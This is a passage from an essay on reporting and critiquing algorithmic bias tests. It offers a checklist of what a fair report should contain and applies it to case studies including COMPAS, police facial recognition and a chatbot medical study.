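1. The system and its version. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that one chatbot name may cover different models over time.

2. The date of the test, which can be long before the date of publication. Microsoft's gender classifier improved enormously in little more than a year.

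3. The task, including what counts as an error. Readers need to know whether software matches faces or classifies them, and whether "reoffended" means that someone committed a crime or that the police made an arrest.

4. The threshold, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results. The National Physical Laboratory ran its significance tests for false positives at 0.8 partly because the differences between groups were visible there. It also published the rates at four other thresholds, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

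5. The number of people in each group, and not only the number of images. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* asks medical researchers for both counts. The 60 black women in the police software test account for nearly 600 searches, if everyone had an equal share. Treating those searches as independent would give their 9.9% false positive rate a standard error of about 1.2 points. The laboratory's figure is 2.6.

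6. Both error rates for every group. At a threshold of 0.9 the police software missed black men most often, while at 0.8 it produced the most false positives for black women. A report with only one of these rates would misidentify who has a problem.

7. The uncertainty of each rate and of the gap, even if the report finds no significant gap.

8. Every comparison the tester made. The laboratory made 12 main comparisons between groups, found five significant differences and said that it didn't need to correct for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction, three of the five survive, including the racial difference in false positives and the difference between black women and black men. The overall difference between men and women does not survive, and the one between age groups narrowly fails.

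9. How closely the test resembles real use. Clear photographs of volunteers may give a poor idea of what happens with a blurred picture from a security camera.

10. Who bears each kind of error. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* notes that a false negative may delay a patient's treatment, while a false positive may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests.

11. What people or older software do in the same job. If judges working without COMPAS make errors that are just as unequal, dropping the program won't make sentencing fairer. If they do better, the case against the program is much stronger than its error rates alone suggest.

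A short news story has no room for all this. It can give the system, date, task and both error rates, and link to the rest.

### What a critic owes

A critic should first name the flaw precisely enough for others to check it. Readers can check the claim that the ACLU used a threshold of 80% when Amazon recommends 99%, but not the claim that its test was "shoddy".

The critic should then say how much correcting the flaw would change the result. Barenstein did this for COMPAS by correcting ProPublica's data and recalculating every rate. A critic who lacks the data for this calculation can say which data would settle the question and which way the correction would probably go.

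A critic who says a finding is out of date should supply newer figures for the same kind of error. The Security Industry Association's figures from June 2026 don't address complaints about false matches, because they cover only missed matches.

The last duty is to judge favourable findings as strictly as unfavourable ones. Someone who rejects the ACLU's test because official portraits are unlike pictures from security cameras must also doubt Idemia's perfect score, which came from clear photographs of volunteers. Likewise, bias researchers who dismiss a study that found no gap must apply the same objection to studies that found one.

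### Four cases

| Case | What the report supplied | What it left out or got wrong | How critics responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Examples and a formula that others could rerun | The effect of the rule against repeating a word; any error rate | Nissim and colleagues removed the rule, showed how the answers changed and still accepted that the software was biased |
| Chatbot medicine study | Chatbots, dates, questions and number of repeats | Error rates for different groups of patients; how doctors would answer | The Foundation for American Innovation found a real fault in one topic, but did not discuss lungs or pain |
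| COMPAS | Counts, threshold, both error rates and the data | The effect of base rates; how judges do without scores; 998 people wrongly kept | Flores and colleagues reanalysed the data, but used a definition under which unequal error rates can't count as bias |
| Police database | People, thresholds, both error rates, standard errors and who bears a false positive | The threshold police use; how many mistakes officers catch | The Home Office wrote of "a limited set of circumstances" without giving the groups, their error rates or the setting |

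Nissim and colleagues do best in the last column because they fixed the fault they found and didn't overstate what the fix proved. The Home Office's summary was uninformative, but the department published the laboratory's full report on the same day, so readers could check the summary against it.

### Two headlines rewritten

The Guardian and Liberty Investigates used the headline "UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology". It doesn't explain what "biased" means, and a reader could easily think the forces wanted a new product, when they wanted their old threshold back. A headline that keeps to the evidence would be:

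> UK police chiefs reversed a change that reduced unequal false matches in face searches

The first paragraph could then give the laboratory's false positive rates for black and white women at a threshold of 0.8, with the number of women in each group, and add that the police won't disclose their own threshold. The evidence still makes the new headline embarrassing for the police chiefs.

ITIF called its article on NIST's 2019 data "The Critics Were Wrong". Its figures for comparisons of two photographs support something narrower:

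> Most of 17 leading face-matching programs falsely match black men at most three times as often as white men

This is good news for a careful buyer, though "at most three times" does not show an absence of bias. The first paragraph should include the facts that the comparison left out black women and that many other programs in NIST's tests had much larger gaps.

Both headlines are duller than the originals. The cost may be small, since negative words brought in few extra clicks in the Upworthy experiments.

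### Testers without access

Strict standards could protect bad products, because an outside tester often can't find out which version a customer runs, what threshold it uses or what its staff do with the results. British police refuse to disclose their threshold, so no outsider could report all eleven items for their searches. Large tests are also expensive, and a campaign group could not get the custody photographs used to test the police software. If editors rejected every report with an item missing, an organisation could avoid criticism by keeping its data secret.

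But an incomplete report can still be fair if its claims go no further than its evidence. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* tells researchers to say when they don't know something on its list, and Alderman and colleagues ask for an explanation when documentation is missing. A tester can follow ISO/IEC without knowing how the software works, but must know the demographic make-up of the population concerned.

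*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* shows how to limit a claim. The researchers tested chatbots through the public websites that patients use. They say their findings describe the answers they got there during a fixed period and shouldn't be treated as a permanent ranking of the models or as evidence about what happened to patients.

The ACLU could have done the same by presenting its 28 false matches as a result for Amazon's default threshold, not as evidence about police searches or race. One wrongful arrest proves that a safeguard can fail, but estimating how often it fails requires records of the matches officers accepted.

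An organisation under criticism should supply any missing fact it has. The Home Office can't fairly dismiss an outside test for using the wrong threshold while it keeps the right one secret. Amazon's answer to the ACLU was more convincing because it named the threshold it recommended and reported a test at it.

Modest claims may be easier for a company to ignore. *Gender Shades* is some evidence against this, since it made claims about only three products and their makers still improved them. A more serious problem is that people drop the conditions when they repeat a claim, as Gerchick and Cagle did with the ACLU's result and Biometric Update did with Idemia's. Writers can make this less likely by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who copies the sentence copies both.
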